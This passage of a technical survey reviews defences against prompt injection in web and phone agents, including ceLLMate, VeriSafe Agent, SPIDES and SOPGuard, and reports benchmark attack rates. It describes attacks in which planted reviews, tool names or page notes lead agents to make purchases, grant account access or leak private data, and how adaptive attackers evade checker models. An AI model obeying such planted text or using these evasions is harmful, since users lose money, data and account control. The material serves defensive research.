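| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Trust labels only | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Rule-based stripping | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| A separate model judges the content | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The labels had almost no effect. The browser issued a valid credential to every script that registered a tool, including the attacker's, so the label marked the malicious tool as trusted. The browser also fixed the label at registration, before the tool had returned any content. This shows that a label is useless if an attacker can get one that marks their tool as trusted. It is not evidence against UCM, which assumes that an honest site operator supplies the labels.

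Rule-based stripping removes the text without interpreting it. This almost eliminated attacks through returned content, but it removed only the tool's description and left its name visible. In a further test, the agent chose the tool because of its name, so 70% of attacks succeeded despite stripping when the name described an essential step in the task. None succeeded when the name was unrelated to the task.

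In the last row, a quarantined model checked the text for injections before the main agent received it. This stopped every attack through descriptions, though zero successes in 80 runs is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%. In the two attacks that succeeded through returned content, the agent had chosen the malicious tool based on its name and called it before the inspection finished.

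Lee and colleagues gave an adaptive attacker the quarantined model's instructions and feedback on each attempt, and it got 15 of 16 description attacks through, usually after one rewrite. The attacker moved the persuasive part into the tool's name, which left little for the model judging the descriptions to find. Lee and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, delaying every tool call until the checker has approved everything the agent can see about the tool, including its name.

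In Lee and colleagues' tests, the undefended agent completed 66 of 80 tasks under attack and the agent with the content check completed 56, while an agent facing no attack completed 61. The difference between 56 and 61 could easily be chance, so there is no clear evidence that the check reduced task success. The attack had helped some undefended agents, because the malicious tool's name guided them through more of the checkout. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every defence with an agent that is not under attack.

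They also tested what happens after an agent reads planted text. In 20 runs, a tool on one page returned an instruction to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. Removing the tool at that point cut attack success only from 80% to 70%, because the instruction was still in the agent's history. Attack success fell to zero when the system also revoked trust in everything the tool had returned. Task Shield runs a similar risk on long tasks because it leaves flagged text in the context with a warning.

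### Tasks that take their next step from the page

All these checks depend on the user's request being specific enough to judge against, and many requests are not. A user may ask an agent to complete the items on a to-do list, pay the bill in an email or follow a seller's instructions for returning faulty headphones. In each case, the agent is supposed to follow instructions that someone else wrote.

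Jia and colleagues use the to-do list as an example of a legitimate case. Their rule considers the whole conversation, so an item on the list counts as serving the request to complete the list. But if an attacker can add to the list, the attacker's item serves that request just as well. The checker could still refuse something absurd or plainly harmful, but then it would be judging harmfulness, which they had set out to avoid.

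Gong and Deng acknowledge that for the request "Pay the bill in the email", their planner can confirm that a payment is expected but not the amount or the recipient. Only the email contains those details. Altering the account number would be a data-flow attack, and a check on meaning can't detect it because paying the wrong account fits the request as plausibly as paying the right one. Gong and Deng plan to extract such values with fixed rules, which would ensure that the number came from the email but not that the email was genuine.

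Task Shield's results provide weak evidence of this. Of the 13 attacks that succeeded against it on GPT-4o, nine were in the banking tasks, some of which involve paying a bill from a file. Jia and colleagues don't analyse these cases, so other explanations are possible.

The *APEX* defence is stricter but has the same limit. It uses a contract, written in advance, that specifies which actions the task permits and where their values may come from. *APEX* concedes that such a contract can't fully express a request to carry out the tasks in an email. It suggests that the user limit who may give instructions and which actions they may authorise, and approve any change to those limits. For the returned headphones, the user might allow the seller to supply a postal address but not to ask for a payment. That would be safer than an open-ended request, but it requires identifying who wrote each passage,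 which this family of defences was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Easy benchmarks

Task Shield and PlanGuard both report attack success near zero, as do many other defences tested on the same benchmarks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, argue that the benchmarks are partly responsible for these low rates. To show how little a defence needs to achieve them, they built a simple filter called the Sanitizer. A language model receives the user's task and each tool's output, and rewrites the output to remove anything that looks like an injection.

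On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the Sanitizer cut attack success from 57.7% to zero and raised task success under attack from 50.0% to 69.2%, about the same as Task Shield. Without attacks, task success fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. On InjecAgent, attack success fell from 8.3% to 0.3%. Gong and Deng's PlanGuard tests started from a much higher attack success rate, 72.8%, on a different model that they had told to obey planted commands. Their figures therefore measure how well PlanGuard blocks attacks on an agent that complies with them, not how much it reduces the risk to an ordinary agent.

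Bhagwatkar and colleagues found specific faults in three benchmarks:

- In AgentDojo, some attacks overwrite information that the user's task needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent can't complete the task however well it resists. Some scoring rules also fail an agent for sending one message too many. Correcting these faults raised an undefended agent's task success under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.
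- Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent didn't choose them, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose freely, attack success without a defence dropped from 73.6% to 9.3%.
- InjecAgent doesn't measure task success at all. PlanGuard's false-alarm rates are a partial substitute, but they don't show how many tasks the agent would finish.

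The second fault also affects the APEX re-test, which found that 14.5% of attacks on part of Agent Security Bench succeeded against Task Shield. Some of those successful attacks may have been harmless calls to a tool that the benchmark supplied. The large loss of task success on AgentDojo is harder to dismiss because it occurred without any attacks.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked their own filter on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. The benchmark's standard attacks never succeeded. Adding attacks disguised as routine, trustworthy information brought the success rate to 12.5%, and adding an adaptive attacker that learned from its failures over ten rounds raised the total to 30.0%. PromptArmor did worse, with a success rate of 8.0% for the standard attacks and 75.5% for all the attacks combined.

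So a filter with a perfect score on the original benchmark failed almost a third of the time against someone trying to beat it. Jia and colleagues describe their results as proof of concept and acknowledge that their checker, Task Shield, could fail if an attacker probed it. They report no adaptive attacks on it. The APEX tests included an adaptive attack that presents malicious aims as required preliminary steps in a reusable set of instructions for an agent. It raised attack success against Task Shield only from zero to 2.3%. This small increase is encouraging, but the attack was designed for agents that load such instructions, not to exploit Task Shield's rule that any score above zero is enough.

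## Writing rules in the application's own terms with ceLLMate and VeriSafe Agent

A checker that compares an agent's action with the user's request has little information to use if the action is only a click. Two systems address this by describing actions in terms of what the application does. ceLLMate covers websites and recognises an order or a change of address from the request the browser sends to the shop. VeriSafe Agent covers phone apps, whose developers expose facts such as the restaurant and time the agent has chosen. In both systems, a model sets the rules once, from the user's request, and ordinary software applies them at every step.

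### A budget and a pair of coordinates

Suppose the user who wants headphones sets a budget, so the agent may check out only if the total is below $50. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this kind of rule with one that lets the agent click only at the point (246, 1023). What lies at that point changes when the page scrolls and differs between screens. A click there has no fixed connection to spending, so the second rule can't limit it.

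Rules about the browser's other commands are hardly better. When Meng and colleagues barred an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News in a preliminary experiment, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. Too many routes lead to the same page for anyone to list and block them all.

To enforce the budget rule, software must recognise the event that places an order and be able to stop it. It also needs the current total when the order goes out, from a source that reviewers and sellers can't write to. It may have to count orders too, because an agent could check out two $49 carts, each within the limit.

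### ceLLMate's site map

When a click changes something on a website, the browser normally sends the site's server an HTTP request. The request has a method (GET usually fetches something and POST usually submits something), an address and sometimes further data. A request's meaning is much more stable than a click's. On GitLab, a POST request to a particular address adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button or script caused it. ceLLMate, which Meng and colleagues published in December 2025, is a Chrome extension that checks these requests before they leave the browser.

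To interpret them, it needs an agent site map, which the site operator would publish at a standard address on the site. Each entry ties one kind of request to a named action. The operator, or another trusted party such as a company's administrator, also writes policies that allow the actions, deny them or allow them on a condition. Part of the example for Amazon looks like this:

| Request | Named action | Available policy |
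|---|---|---|
| GET, to the cart page | ViewCart | Allow |
| POST, to the cart | UpdateCart | Allow |
| POST, to the address that places an order | PlaceOrder | Allow if the total is no more than a chosen maximum |

ceLLMate can't read the total from Amazon's order request, so the entry for PlaceOrder also identifies the element of the checkout page that displays it. ceLLMate monitors that element and keeps its latest value, because the page has gone by the time the browser sends the order. It also slows the agent down so that the total can update after a change to the cart. An optional counter can limit the agent to one order.

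A review elsewhere on the page can't change the number in that element. Without such a pointer, the budget rule is hard to enforce. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, which covers COBRA, a later defence that reuses part of ceLLMate. If a checkout request lists only product identifiers, COBRA has to find the price on the screen, where an advertisement or a review can show a similar-looking price, so it can't guarantee that the agent stays within the limit.

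### Choosing the permissions for one task

When the user gives the agent a task, a language model first lists the sites that the task names. For each site, it selects the smallest set of policies sufficient for the task and fills in values such as the $50 maximum. The model receives only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so text on a web page can't influence the selection. The user reviews the selection in a dialog box and can edit it before confirming. After that, the permissions stay the same until the user changes them, and ceLLMate blocks requests to unrelated sites.

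For the headphones, the selected policies would let the agent view and update the cart and place an order of up to $50. If the planted review persuaded the agent to change the delivery address in the account settings, ceLLMate would block the browser's request because none of those policies allows it. UCM keeps the agent from reading the review, while ceLLMate limits the damage if the agent reads and obeys it. Some shops also let customers enter a new address when they place an order, and there the operator would have to write a condition on the address too.

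The user has to be specific. A request to buy a coffee maker gets no permissions if it doesn't name a shop, and neither does a request to follow the commands on a website. Meng and colleagues prefer refusing to guessing, because a refusal is somewhat inconvenient for the user but gives an attacker no permissions to exploit.

### How well ceLLMate chose and blocked

Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 tasks for shopping, travel and software-project sites. Two researchers labelled each task with the fewest policies it needed. GPT-5.1 chose exactly those policies for 201 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 204 and Claude Opus 4.5 for 207. No model scored below 94% on any type of site. The models were less reliable when they also had to fill in values. On the 32 shopping tasks that required this, they got everything right in 81% to 97% of cases, and a common error was leaving out a quantity.

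Choosing too few policies makes the task fail, while choosing too many gives an attacker more permissions to exploit. One model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart and selected permission to add items to the cart. The user would have to notice this mistake in the dialog box. The tasks were also clearer than many real requests, because the researchers had rewritten vague tasks to include details such as an exact product and a price limit.

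In the attack test, Meng and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already taken over the agent completely, because they had found that WASP's fixed attacks seldom worked on the models they tried. They wrote 12 scripts instead of using injections, one for each of WASP's attacker goals on GitLab. The user's task was to comment on an issue or upvote it. ceLLMate selected permission to read and write issues, and it blocked all 12 scripts.

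As with UCM's result on WASP, this outcome is expected from the design, because all 12 goals required an action outside the policy. The researchers left out WASP's attacks on the Reddit-like forum, where the agent is allowed to post comments and the harm is in the wording. They also didn't measure how many ordinary tasks an agent completes under ceLLMate's restrictions.

Zingrillo and colleagues measured how much protection the site map itself provides. They ran WASP's 21 attacks against COBRA's request checker with and without ceLLMate's site maps for GitLab and Reddit. Without the maps, the checker could restrict only which sites the agent contacted. It blocked the five attacks that sent something to another site, but all 14 attacks that misused a function of the same site succeeded. With the maps, it blocked all 19, and the agent still completed every harmless task. The other two attacks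 depended on the wording of text that the agent had permission to post, and no rule about requests could catch them.

Those 14 attacks are like the change of delivery address, which Chrome's limits on sites would also allow. A map of the site's functions can stop them without having a model judge each action.

ceLLMate's checks add little delay. Eleven page visits on GitLab took 13.9 seconds without ceLLMate, 14.9 seconds with a map of 100 entries (7.25% longer) and 16.0 seconds with 300 entries (15% longer). A real agent spends most of its time waiting for its model, so a user would probably not notice the difference.

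### A restaurant booking in logical form

*Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Im and colleagues, March 2025) applies a similar idea to phones. Its system, VeriSafe Agent, checks an action before the phone carries it out, because nobody can take back a payment or a message.

The app's developer supplies the vocabulary for the rules. A restaurant app might expose a state called RestaurantInfo, which holds the restaurant's name, and one called ReserveInfo, which holds the date, the time and whether a table is available. The developer also marks the places in the app's code where these values change. When the agent taps a marked button, VeriSafe's code intercepts the tap, works out what the new value would be, and runs the button's normal code only if the check allows it.

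Lee and colleagues work through an instruction to book a table at restaurant R for some time before 7 pm, and to leave things alone if R has no table by then. GPT-4o translates it into three rules, in which ∧ means "and":

1. RestaurantInfo(name = "R") ∧ ReserveInfo(date = Today, time < 19:00, available = True) → Reserve
2. Reserve ∧ ReserveResult(success = True) → Done
3. RestaurantInfo(name = "R") ∧ ReserveInfo(date = Today, time < 19:00, available ≠ True) → Done

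The first rule lets the agent make the reservation only when every condition on the left is true. The second ends the task once the app confirms the booking. The third ends it without a booking if R has no table before seven.

At the start, all values are undefined and every condition counts as false. Suppose the agent enters the name of another restaurant, S, and taps the search button. The name would become "S", which contradicts the first rule, so VeriSafe discards the change and warns the agent. The agent can override the warning by repeating the tap, because a wrong value may be a step towards the right one. For instance, an agent that has to order three apples may need to add them one at a time.

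The agent then searches for R and chooses a table at 20:00. If it tries to press Reserve, VeriSafe treats this as a critical action and blocks every attempt, because 20:00 isn't before 19:00. It also lists the conditions the agent hasn't met yet. Once the agent changes the time to 18:00 and the app reports a free table, all the conditions in the first rule hold and the agent can reserve the table.

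Translating the user's instruction into rules is the weakest step, because a mistake there makes every later check wrong. Software therefore verifies that each rule uses the developer's states correctly. A second model translates the rules back into English, and a third compares the result with the user's instruction. None of these models receives text from the screen, so a planted review can't change the rules.

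### The test on 300 instructions

Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 instructions in 18 popular apps. In 150 cases, the recorded actions did what the instruction required. In the other 150, the researchers had altered the instruction so that the same actions were wrong, for example by changing a search for top-selling books into one for new releases.

At its best, VeriSafe classified 98.33% of the cases correctly. It raised a false alarm in 2.7% of the correct cases (about four) and missed the error in 0.7% of the wrong ones (about one). These rates apply to whole tasks, so they don't compound across screens as the visual classifier's error rates do in the MIRAGE study.

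The 98.33% accuracy is also based on the assumption that VeriSafe has a stored list of the relevant states from an earlier success with the instruction. Without that list, accuracy was 94.3%, or about 17 errors instead of five. Lee and colleagues leave building such a memory to future work.

The checks also helped the agent complete more tasks. On 25 difficult tasks, averaging about 19 steps, the agent alone completed 10. It completed 19 with VeriSafe's feedback, and 23 with the stored list as well. Two methods that had a language model review each action did not help it complete any of the tasks it had failed. VeriSafe uses language models mainly to translate the instruction, so its cost hardly grows with the length of the task.

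### No attacker in the evaluation

Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe only against the agent's own mistakes, with no planted text, so the 0.7% miss rate is not an attack success rate. An error made by altering one detail of an instruction may look nothing like an action an attacker chose, and VeriSafe's design has several features that would matter more against an attacker.

The first is that VeriSafe relies on the agent to flag critical actions. An agent that is merely error-prone will usually flag the Reserve button, but one under an attacker's control might not. The action would then get only the advisory check, which the agent can override by repeating the action. The developer could mark such buttons as critical instead, but Lee and colleagues didn't build or test this.

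VeriSafe and ceLLMate also make opposite assumptions about actions that their rules don't mention. ceLLMate allows only what the task needs, while VeriSafe's rules set conditions for the user's own goals, and its published design has no general ban on other actions. If a planted review led a shopping agent to change the delivery address, and the user's request had produced no condition on the address, VeriSafe might find no violated condition.

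A smaller weakness is that VeriSafe compares text by similarity of meaning, so "Jan 01" can match "January 1st". An attacker who can choose a seller's or restaurant's name could try one close enough to the expected name to pass the check.

VeriSafe may therefore stop some injection attacks, but its defence has not been measured against any. For example, an attack that made the agent book a different restaurant would contradict the first rule, if the agent flagged the booking as critical.

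### What developers have to supply

ceLLMate needs a list of a site's functions. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 of GitLab's project functions, and compare the work to writing documentation for programmers. It is more work than labelling a site for UCM. Someone also has to update the map whenever the site changes the relevant requests. But the site's own code can stay as it is, so an outside organisation could write and maintain the map.

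VeriSafe requires changes to the app's code. Lee and colleagues estimate about ten added lines per app, but elsewhere they estimate five to ten lines per state, and even the restaurant booking uses several states. They didn't measure this by modifying the 18 apps, which were commercial products whose code they couldn't change. Instead, they annotated the screens by hand to imitate developers' annotations. The accuracy figures therefore reflect careful annotation by people who understood the system. *CORA* (2026), which proposes another safeguard for phone agents, calls VeriSafe's approach promising but lists brittle rules among the drawbacks of existing defences.

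VeriSafe builds its rules from the states an app exposes, so it can't check anything in an app that exposes none. Lee and colleagues considered having a language model infer the states from the screen, but warn that the model's mistakes could undermine the whole system. An inferred state could also come from text that an attacker wrote.

ceLLMate still helps a little when a site has no map, because it can keep the agent away from unrelated sites. Within the permitted site, Meng and colleagues say that it "falls back to the status quo", which means that the agent is as exposed as it was before. The same applies to an incomplete map. If the operator forgets the request that changes a delivery address, ceLLMate can't restrict it, and the user may wrongly believe that it does.

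Most sites will have no map for now. Zingrillo and colleagues built a crawler that explores a site and has a model draft the map. The drafts covered every function needed for 18 of 25 general web tasks and 18 of 26 tasks on a Reddit-like site, about 70% of each set. The researchers still want the site operator to review each draft and the user to approve it. The review matters for security as well as completeness, because the crawler reads pages that strangers have written on.

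### Permitted actions with the wrong cause or the wrong values

Rules of this kind limit what an agent can do, but an attacker's text can still determine which of the permitted actions it takes. Suppose the user wants the agent to order the headphones if reviewers find them comfortable, and otherwise to save them to a wishlist. ceLLMate has to permit both actions for the whole task, so a false review can trigger the order and the policy will allow the request. Zingrillo and colleagues make this criticism of ceLLMate, whose permissions don't change as the task moves from one branch to another.

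Fixed permissions block an attack that manipulates the interface only if the resulting action is outside the policy. Meng and colleagues write that fixed permissions block all such attacks, including those that steer an agent towards one of its planned options. Elsewhere, they acknowledge that ceLLMate can't prevent the misuse of permitted actions and doesn't record whether untrusted text influenced a request, a task SPIDES addresses.

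False values are a related problem. The $50 rule checks the price but not the product, so an attacker's $49 headphones would pass. The operator could add a condition on the product's identifier, but the user would have to know the identifier or have a trustworthy way to find it. VeriSafe has the same problem. It can check that the restaurant is R because the user named R. If the user had asked for the restaurant with the best reviews, the agent would have to take the name from text that strangers wrote, and the app would correctly report that the agent had selected that restaurant.

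Free text is even harder to constrain. A rule can allow the agent to comment on a GitLab issue and limit it to one comment, but it can't verify that the comment contains what the user meant.

### When the agent clicks Approve

A list of sensitive actions might include purchases, deletions and messages but leave out permission dialogs, which are easy to mistake for a formality. One click on a permission dialog can give a stranger access to the user's account that continues after the agent has finished. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, measured how easily a web page can cause this.

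Hossen's October 2026 study tested agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in two situations, with all the sites running on Hossen's own server. In the first, the user asked for a summary of a page, and a note on that page presented approving another program's access to the account as a step in the work. In the second, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks, and the page supplied a webhook, an address where the service would send the account's future billing events. In both, the user was already signed in, and the task didn't name the program or the address.

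| Defence | Unrequested access granted | Requested access granted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 of 73 runs | 19 of 19 runs |
| An instruction to the model | 7 of 10 runs | 9 of 10 runs |
| A check at the service | 0 of 70 runs | 73 of 73 runs |

Without a defence, the agent granted the access every time. When a harmless note replaced the planted one, the agent never tried to grant it in 92 runs. Each situation used a single, prominent note, so the 100% rate doesn't apply to every attack. In a separate version of the pages, a less direct note in small print worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4 of 10 runs.

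The instruction stated explicitly that only the user's task could authorise an approval. When Hossen tested it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the summary task, it still failed in 7 of 10 runs. It failed in only 1 of 10 when the pages labelled the planted note as untrusted and used standard permission wording. The samples are small, but they suggest that helpful labels on test pages can make an instruction look much more effective than it is.

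The third defence moves the decision out of the model. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of exactly what the task authorises, such as one named program and one named account. It rejects any approval that isn't on the list. The agents still followed the planted note and sent a forbidden request in all 70 runs, often more than once. The service rejected all of these requests.

As with ceLLMate's 12 scripts, the zero follows from the design, since the attack tasks authorised nothing and there was no other way to get access. The more useful result comes from a task that named one account while the page requested access to a similar one. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, and the service refused. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and never tried in eight runs. A rule that named only the program would have let Claude's requests through, so a rule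 for permission dialogs has to specify the account as well. Hossen adds that it should specify how much access the program gets, which the experiment didn't vary.

A browser check like ceLLMate's could enforce part of this. A request to register a webhook contains the address, so the browser can compare it with the one the user named. A request to approve access may not identify the program or the account, because the service already has those details. ceLLMate could refuse every approval during a summary task, but it would need the service's help to allow one and refuse another. On a phone, the operating system displays many permission dialogs itself, so the states an app's developer exposes to VeriSafe Agent wouldn't cover them.

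Hossen's check requires the service to know that an agent is operating the session and to receive the list through a channel that web pages can't write to. In the experiment, either Hossen supplied the list directly or a simple program extracted it from two fixed forms of request. Ordinary requests would need a more capable extractor, whose errors would block actions the user wanted or allow ones they didn't. A user who asks the agent to complete whatever setup tasks a page lists would have to restate the request with the actual address, even if the page contained no attack.

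Blocking the click also didn't remove the planted text from the agent's answer. In 49 of the 53 summary runs where the service refused the approval, the agent's final report still included approving the access as a next step for the user. The user is signed in and authorized to do so, and a rule that restricts only the agent wouldn't stop them. Hossen therefore recommends that the service report its refusal to the user directly.

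## Tracking what influenced each browser action with SPIDES

ceLLMate can limit an agent to a single order of up to $50, but it has no record of whether the user's request or a planted review led the agent to place that order. SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps such a record. Its software tracks whether outsiders' text could have influenced the agent's next action and whether private data could leave with it. If an action breaks the rules on either point, the user has to approve it.

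### Labels that follow the data

SPIDES relies on information-flow control, a technique that dates from the 1970s. In the version described in Microsoft's June 2026 introduction, *Information-flow control*, the software labels every piece of data, carries the labels over to anything derived from that data, and checks them before each action. Each label has an integrity part, which shows whether outsiders may have written or altered the data, and a confidentiality part, which lists who may read it.

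When an agent combines several pieces of data, the result gets the strictest version of each part. If z comes from x and y, with integrity I and permitted readers R, then:

I(z) = Trusted only if I(x) = Trusted and I(y) = Trusted

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

So one untrusted source makes the result untrusted, and only someone who could read both sources may read the result. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to know the figures yet. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Once the agent has read both, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't reply to Marco without approval. This prevents a leak even though there is no attacker.

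The integrity part works like Biba's low-water mark policy, which Prismata adapts for page elements. UCM has no equivalent of the confidentiality part, so it doesn't restrict where private data can go.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) had already applied such labels to agents with dedicated tools. Its system, FIDES, gets the labels from the tools. An email's headers, for instance, identify the sender and the recipients. SPIDES had to handle web pages, which usually provide no comparable information about their individual parts, and clicks, which have no fixed effect that a rule could refer to.

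### Labels on the shop page

The user keeps a list of trusted sites, and Zverev and colleagues assume that the user has accounts only on those. The operators of these sites label the elements of their pages. One attribute shows whether the operator can vouch for the content, and another lists the sites that may receive it. SPIDES ignores labels from any other site and treats all of that site's content as untrusted and public, including an outside advertiser's frame on the shop's page.

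An element without a label takes the label of its nearest labelled ancestor in the DOM. If no ancestor has a label, SPIDES treats the element as trusted and public. This saves the operator work, but the agent will trust a review box that the operator forgot to label.

SPIDES agents work from the accessibility tree, which can merge several elements into one line. For example, the shop's words "Latest review:" and the review may appear on the same line. Zverev and colleagues modified Playwright, the software that operates the browser, so each piece of text keeps its own label. SPIDES can then hide the review and leave the shop's words visible.

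The software also keeps a label for the agent's context, meaning everything the agent has seen so far. This label has an integrity part, I_ctx, and a set of permitted readers, R_ctx. It starts as trusted and public. Before the agent receives a new passage with label (I, R), the software hides the passage if showing it would make the context label stricter:

hide if (I_ctx = Trusted and I = Untrusted) or R_ctx ⊄ R

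The second condition applies when a site that could receive what the agent currently knows isn't allowed to read the new passage. The agent then gets a variable name such as [var_2] instead of the passage. The same rule hides any login details or private notes that the user supplies with the task.

On the headphones page, the agent would see the title, the price and the Buy button. It would see [var_2] instead of the planted review and [var_3] instead of the saved card number. SPIDES hides the review because it is untrusted, and the card number because only the user and the shop may read it. UCM would hide the review but not the card number.

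### Querying a hidden value or revealing it

An agent can use a hidden value in two ways. The first is to ask a quarantined model a question about it, as in Willison's original pattern. The answer goes into another variable that the agent doesn't see, so the context label stays the same and the answer can be free text.

The other way is to reveal the value to the agent. The software then adds the value's label to the context label. If the agent reveals the card number, its context is still trusted, but the only permitted readers are now the user and the shop. If it reveals the review, its context is untrusted for the rest of the task, because the context label can only become stricter.

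Suppose the user wants the headphones only if most reviewers find them comfortable. The agent can have the quarantined model check this, but the agent has to reveal the answer to know whether to buy. Its context then becomes untrusted, so it needs the user's approval to click Buy. With UCM, the agent would receive true or false directly and could complete the purchase without asking.

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues record the type of an answer in its label, so a policy can accept a Boolean from an untrusted source because it carries only one bit of information. But one bit can still decide whether the agent buys something, and SPIDES makes no exception for short answers.

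### When an action can go ahead

SPIDES has two policies, both based on those in FIDES. Suppose an action uses hidden values with labels (I_1, R_1) to (I_n, R_n) and targets an element belonging to site o.

**Trusted action (P_T):** I_ctx = Trusted, and I_i = Trusted for every value i

**Permitted flow (P_F):** o ∈ R_ctx ∩ R_1 ∩ … ∩ R_n

P_T requires that nothing untrusted could have influenced the decision to act or the values used. P_F requires that the receiving site may read everything the agent has seen, as well as every hidden value that the action would send. The policy that applies depends on the command and the site:

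| Agent's command | On a trusted site | On any other site |
|---|---|---|
| Read the page or wait | Always allowed | Always allowed |
| Type without submitting, fill in a form or choose an option | P_T or P_F | P_T or P_F |
| Click, navigate, press a key or submit | P_T | P_T or P_F |
| Run program code in the page | Always blocked | Always blocked |

If an action fails its policy, SPIDES asks the user. SPIDES applies a stricter rule to clicks on trusted sites because those are the only sites where the user has accounts, and so the only ones where a click can place an order or delete something in the user's name. On other sites, the main danger is that the agent gives away private data. SPIDES doesn't try to determine whether the user is logged in, because a sign-in on one site can carry over to others.

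Where satisfying either policy is enough, private data can go to a site outside its list of readers as long as nothing untrusted influenced the action, on the presumption that the user wanted the data sent. Costa and colleagues describe this as a form of robust declassification. If untrusted text may have influenced the action, only permitted readers can receive the data. The drawback is that SPIDES doesn't catch the agent's own mistakes. If an agent that has seen only trusted content enters the card number on the wrong site, P_T holds and SPIDES allows the action without asking anyone.

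Forms may leave another gap. Suppose the agent fills in a field with a hidden value that is public but untrusted. P_F allows this because anyone may read the value. The agent then clicks Submit, which P_T allows because the agent's context is still trusted and the click contains no hidden value. Allowing both steps is convenient for posting a summary of reviews, but dangerous if the value is an account number for a payment. Zverev and colleagues don't describe any check on what a form already contains when the agent submits it. They also assume that a site does nothing important before the form is submitted, which isn't true of pages that save each change as the user types.

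Private information can also leak through the agent's choices, because someone who sees which actions it takes may be able to infer a little about the data behind them. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that preventing it completely would be too restrictive.

### SOPGuard and flows between sites

Under the same-origin policy, browsers prevent a script from one site from reading another site's data. An agent can bypass this rule without any script, because what it reads on one site stays in its history when it opens the next. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) measures how often this leads to leaks and introduces a defence called SOPGuard.

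The main tests used BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. The agent handled private data on one site, such as a bank, and then did an ordinary task on another, such as Reddit, where an attacker had planted a request for that data. With GPT-5.4 as the agent's model, automatically refined attacks obtained the exact data in 31% to 100% of runs, depending on the pair of sites. Data also leaked without an attacker. When a page displayed another site inside a frame and the user asked the agent to post a summary of the page there, the agent included the framed site's private data every time.

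SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from. When the agent produces new text, the agent's own model identifies which earlier items the text is based on, and the text inherits their labels. If the agent tries to enter text from one site on another, the user has to approve it. SOPGuard stopped every leak in the tests, and tasks took only 2% to 6% longer.

Wang and colleagues had a model trace the sources of new text because the simpler rule, under which the text inherits every label in the history, would cause many needless warnings. The tracing was accurate on ordinary pages: with GPT-5.4, the overlap between the model's labels and those of human annotators averaged at least 0.955 out of 1, even with ten sites in the history. But during an attack, the model doing the tracing has also read the attacker's text, which could cause it to leave out a source. SPIDES does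 use the simpler rule for everything the agent has seen, and software applies it without using a model. Hiding values keeps the rule from becoming too strict, because a value the agent never sees doesn't affect its context label.

In the same study, two detectors that look for injections caught nearly every attack but also flagged many clean real-world pages. WARD flagged 26% to 47% of these pages, depending on the site, although it had wrongly flagged only 0.26% of agent steps on WebArena. WebSentinel flagged 6% to 44%. At those rates, the detectors would interrupt a lot of harmless browsing.

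SOPGuard and SPIDES differ most in which flows they treat as dangerous. In one task on MicroNet, the test network that Zverev and colleagues built, the agent has to compare a discount on a deals site with the price on a shopping search engine, so it must carry the product's name from one site to the other. SOPGuard required approval in all 25 runs. SPIDES required none in 21 runs, and its nine approval requests in the remaining four had other causes, such as the agent revealing a hidden value.

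In the other case, a private message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into the public profile. The message and the profile are on the same site, so SOPGuard didn't intervene, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES blocked it every time. Its rules let an agent that has read the message type the address into the profile form, because the site is a permitted reader, but not click "Save changes", which requires a trusted context.

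### The MicroNet comparison

MicroNet has 470 pages across 28 linked sites, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. Sixteen of the sites are on the user's trusted list. Of the 56 ordinary tasks, 22 require the agent to move information between sites, and 15 require it to choose an action based on untrusted or private data.

There are also 56 attacks, half of which try to make the agent do something unauthorised and half of which try to leak private data. The attacker may run a whole site, post on a trusted one or control a frame such as an advertisement. In 50 attacks, the planted text is an instruction. In the other six, it is false data that the agent needs for the user's task.

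Zverev and colleagues ran every task and attack five times with each of five models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. To represent a worst-case adversary, they assumed that any planted instruction that reached the main model took it over. When an instruction reached the model, the test software replaced the model's choice with a fixed series of commands that would achieve the attacker's goal.

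No attack succeeded against SPIDES on any model. Depending on the model, 4.6% to 6.8% succeeded against UCM and 53.2% to 73.2% against SOPGuard. Without a defence, the range was about 58% to 96%. The results for Claude Sonnet 5 show where the differences came from:

| Defence | Success of planted instructions | Success of false data | Success on tasks that don't depend on restricted data | Success on tasks that do |
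|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 50.0% | 84.9% | 100.0% |
| SOPGuard | 77.2% | 40.0% | 86.3% | 100.0% |
| UCM | 0.0% | 56.7% | 41.5% | 96.0% |
| UCM+ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 81.3% |
| SPIDES | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.1% | 96.0% |

SOPGuard does poorly here mainly because it was built to prevent private data from being sent to a different site, and only 17 of the 56 attacks try to do that. The other 39 stay within one site or aim at an unauthorised action, so this result doesn't contradict SOPGuard's perfect score on its own benchmark.

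UCM stopped every planted instruction and failed only against false data, a weakness that Nikolić and colleagues had themselves described. The agent acts on the quarantined model's answers, and UCM doesn't record that they came from an untrusted source. UCM's overall attack success rate was low because only six of the 56 attacks used false data. If half had used false data, the rate would have been about 22% to 32%.

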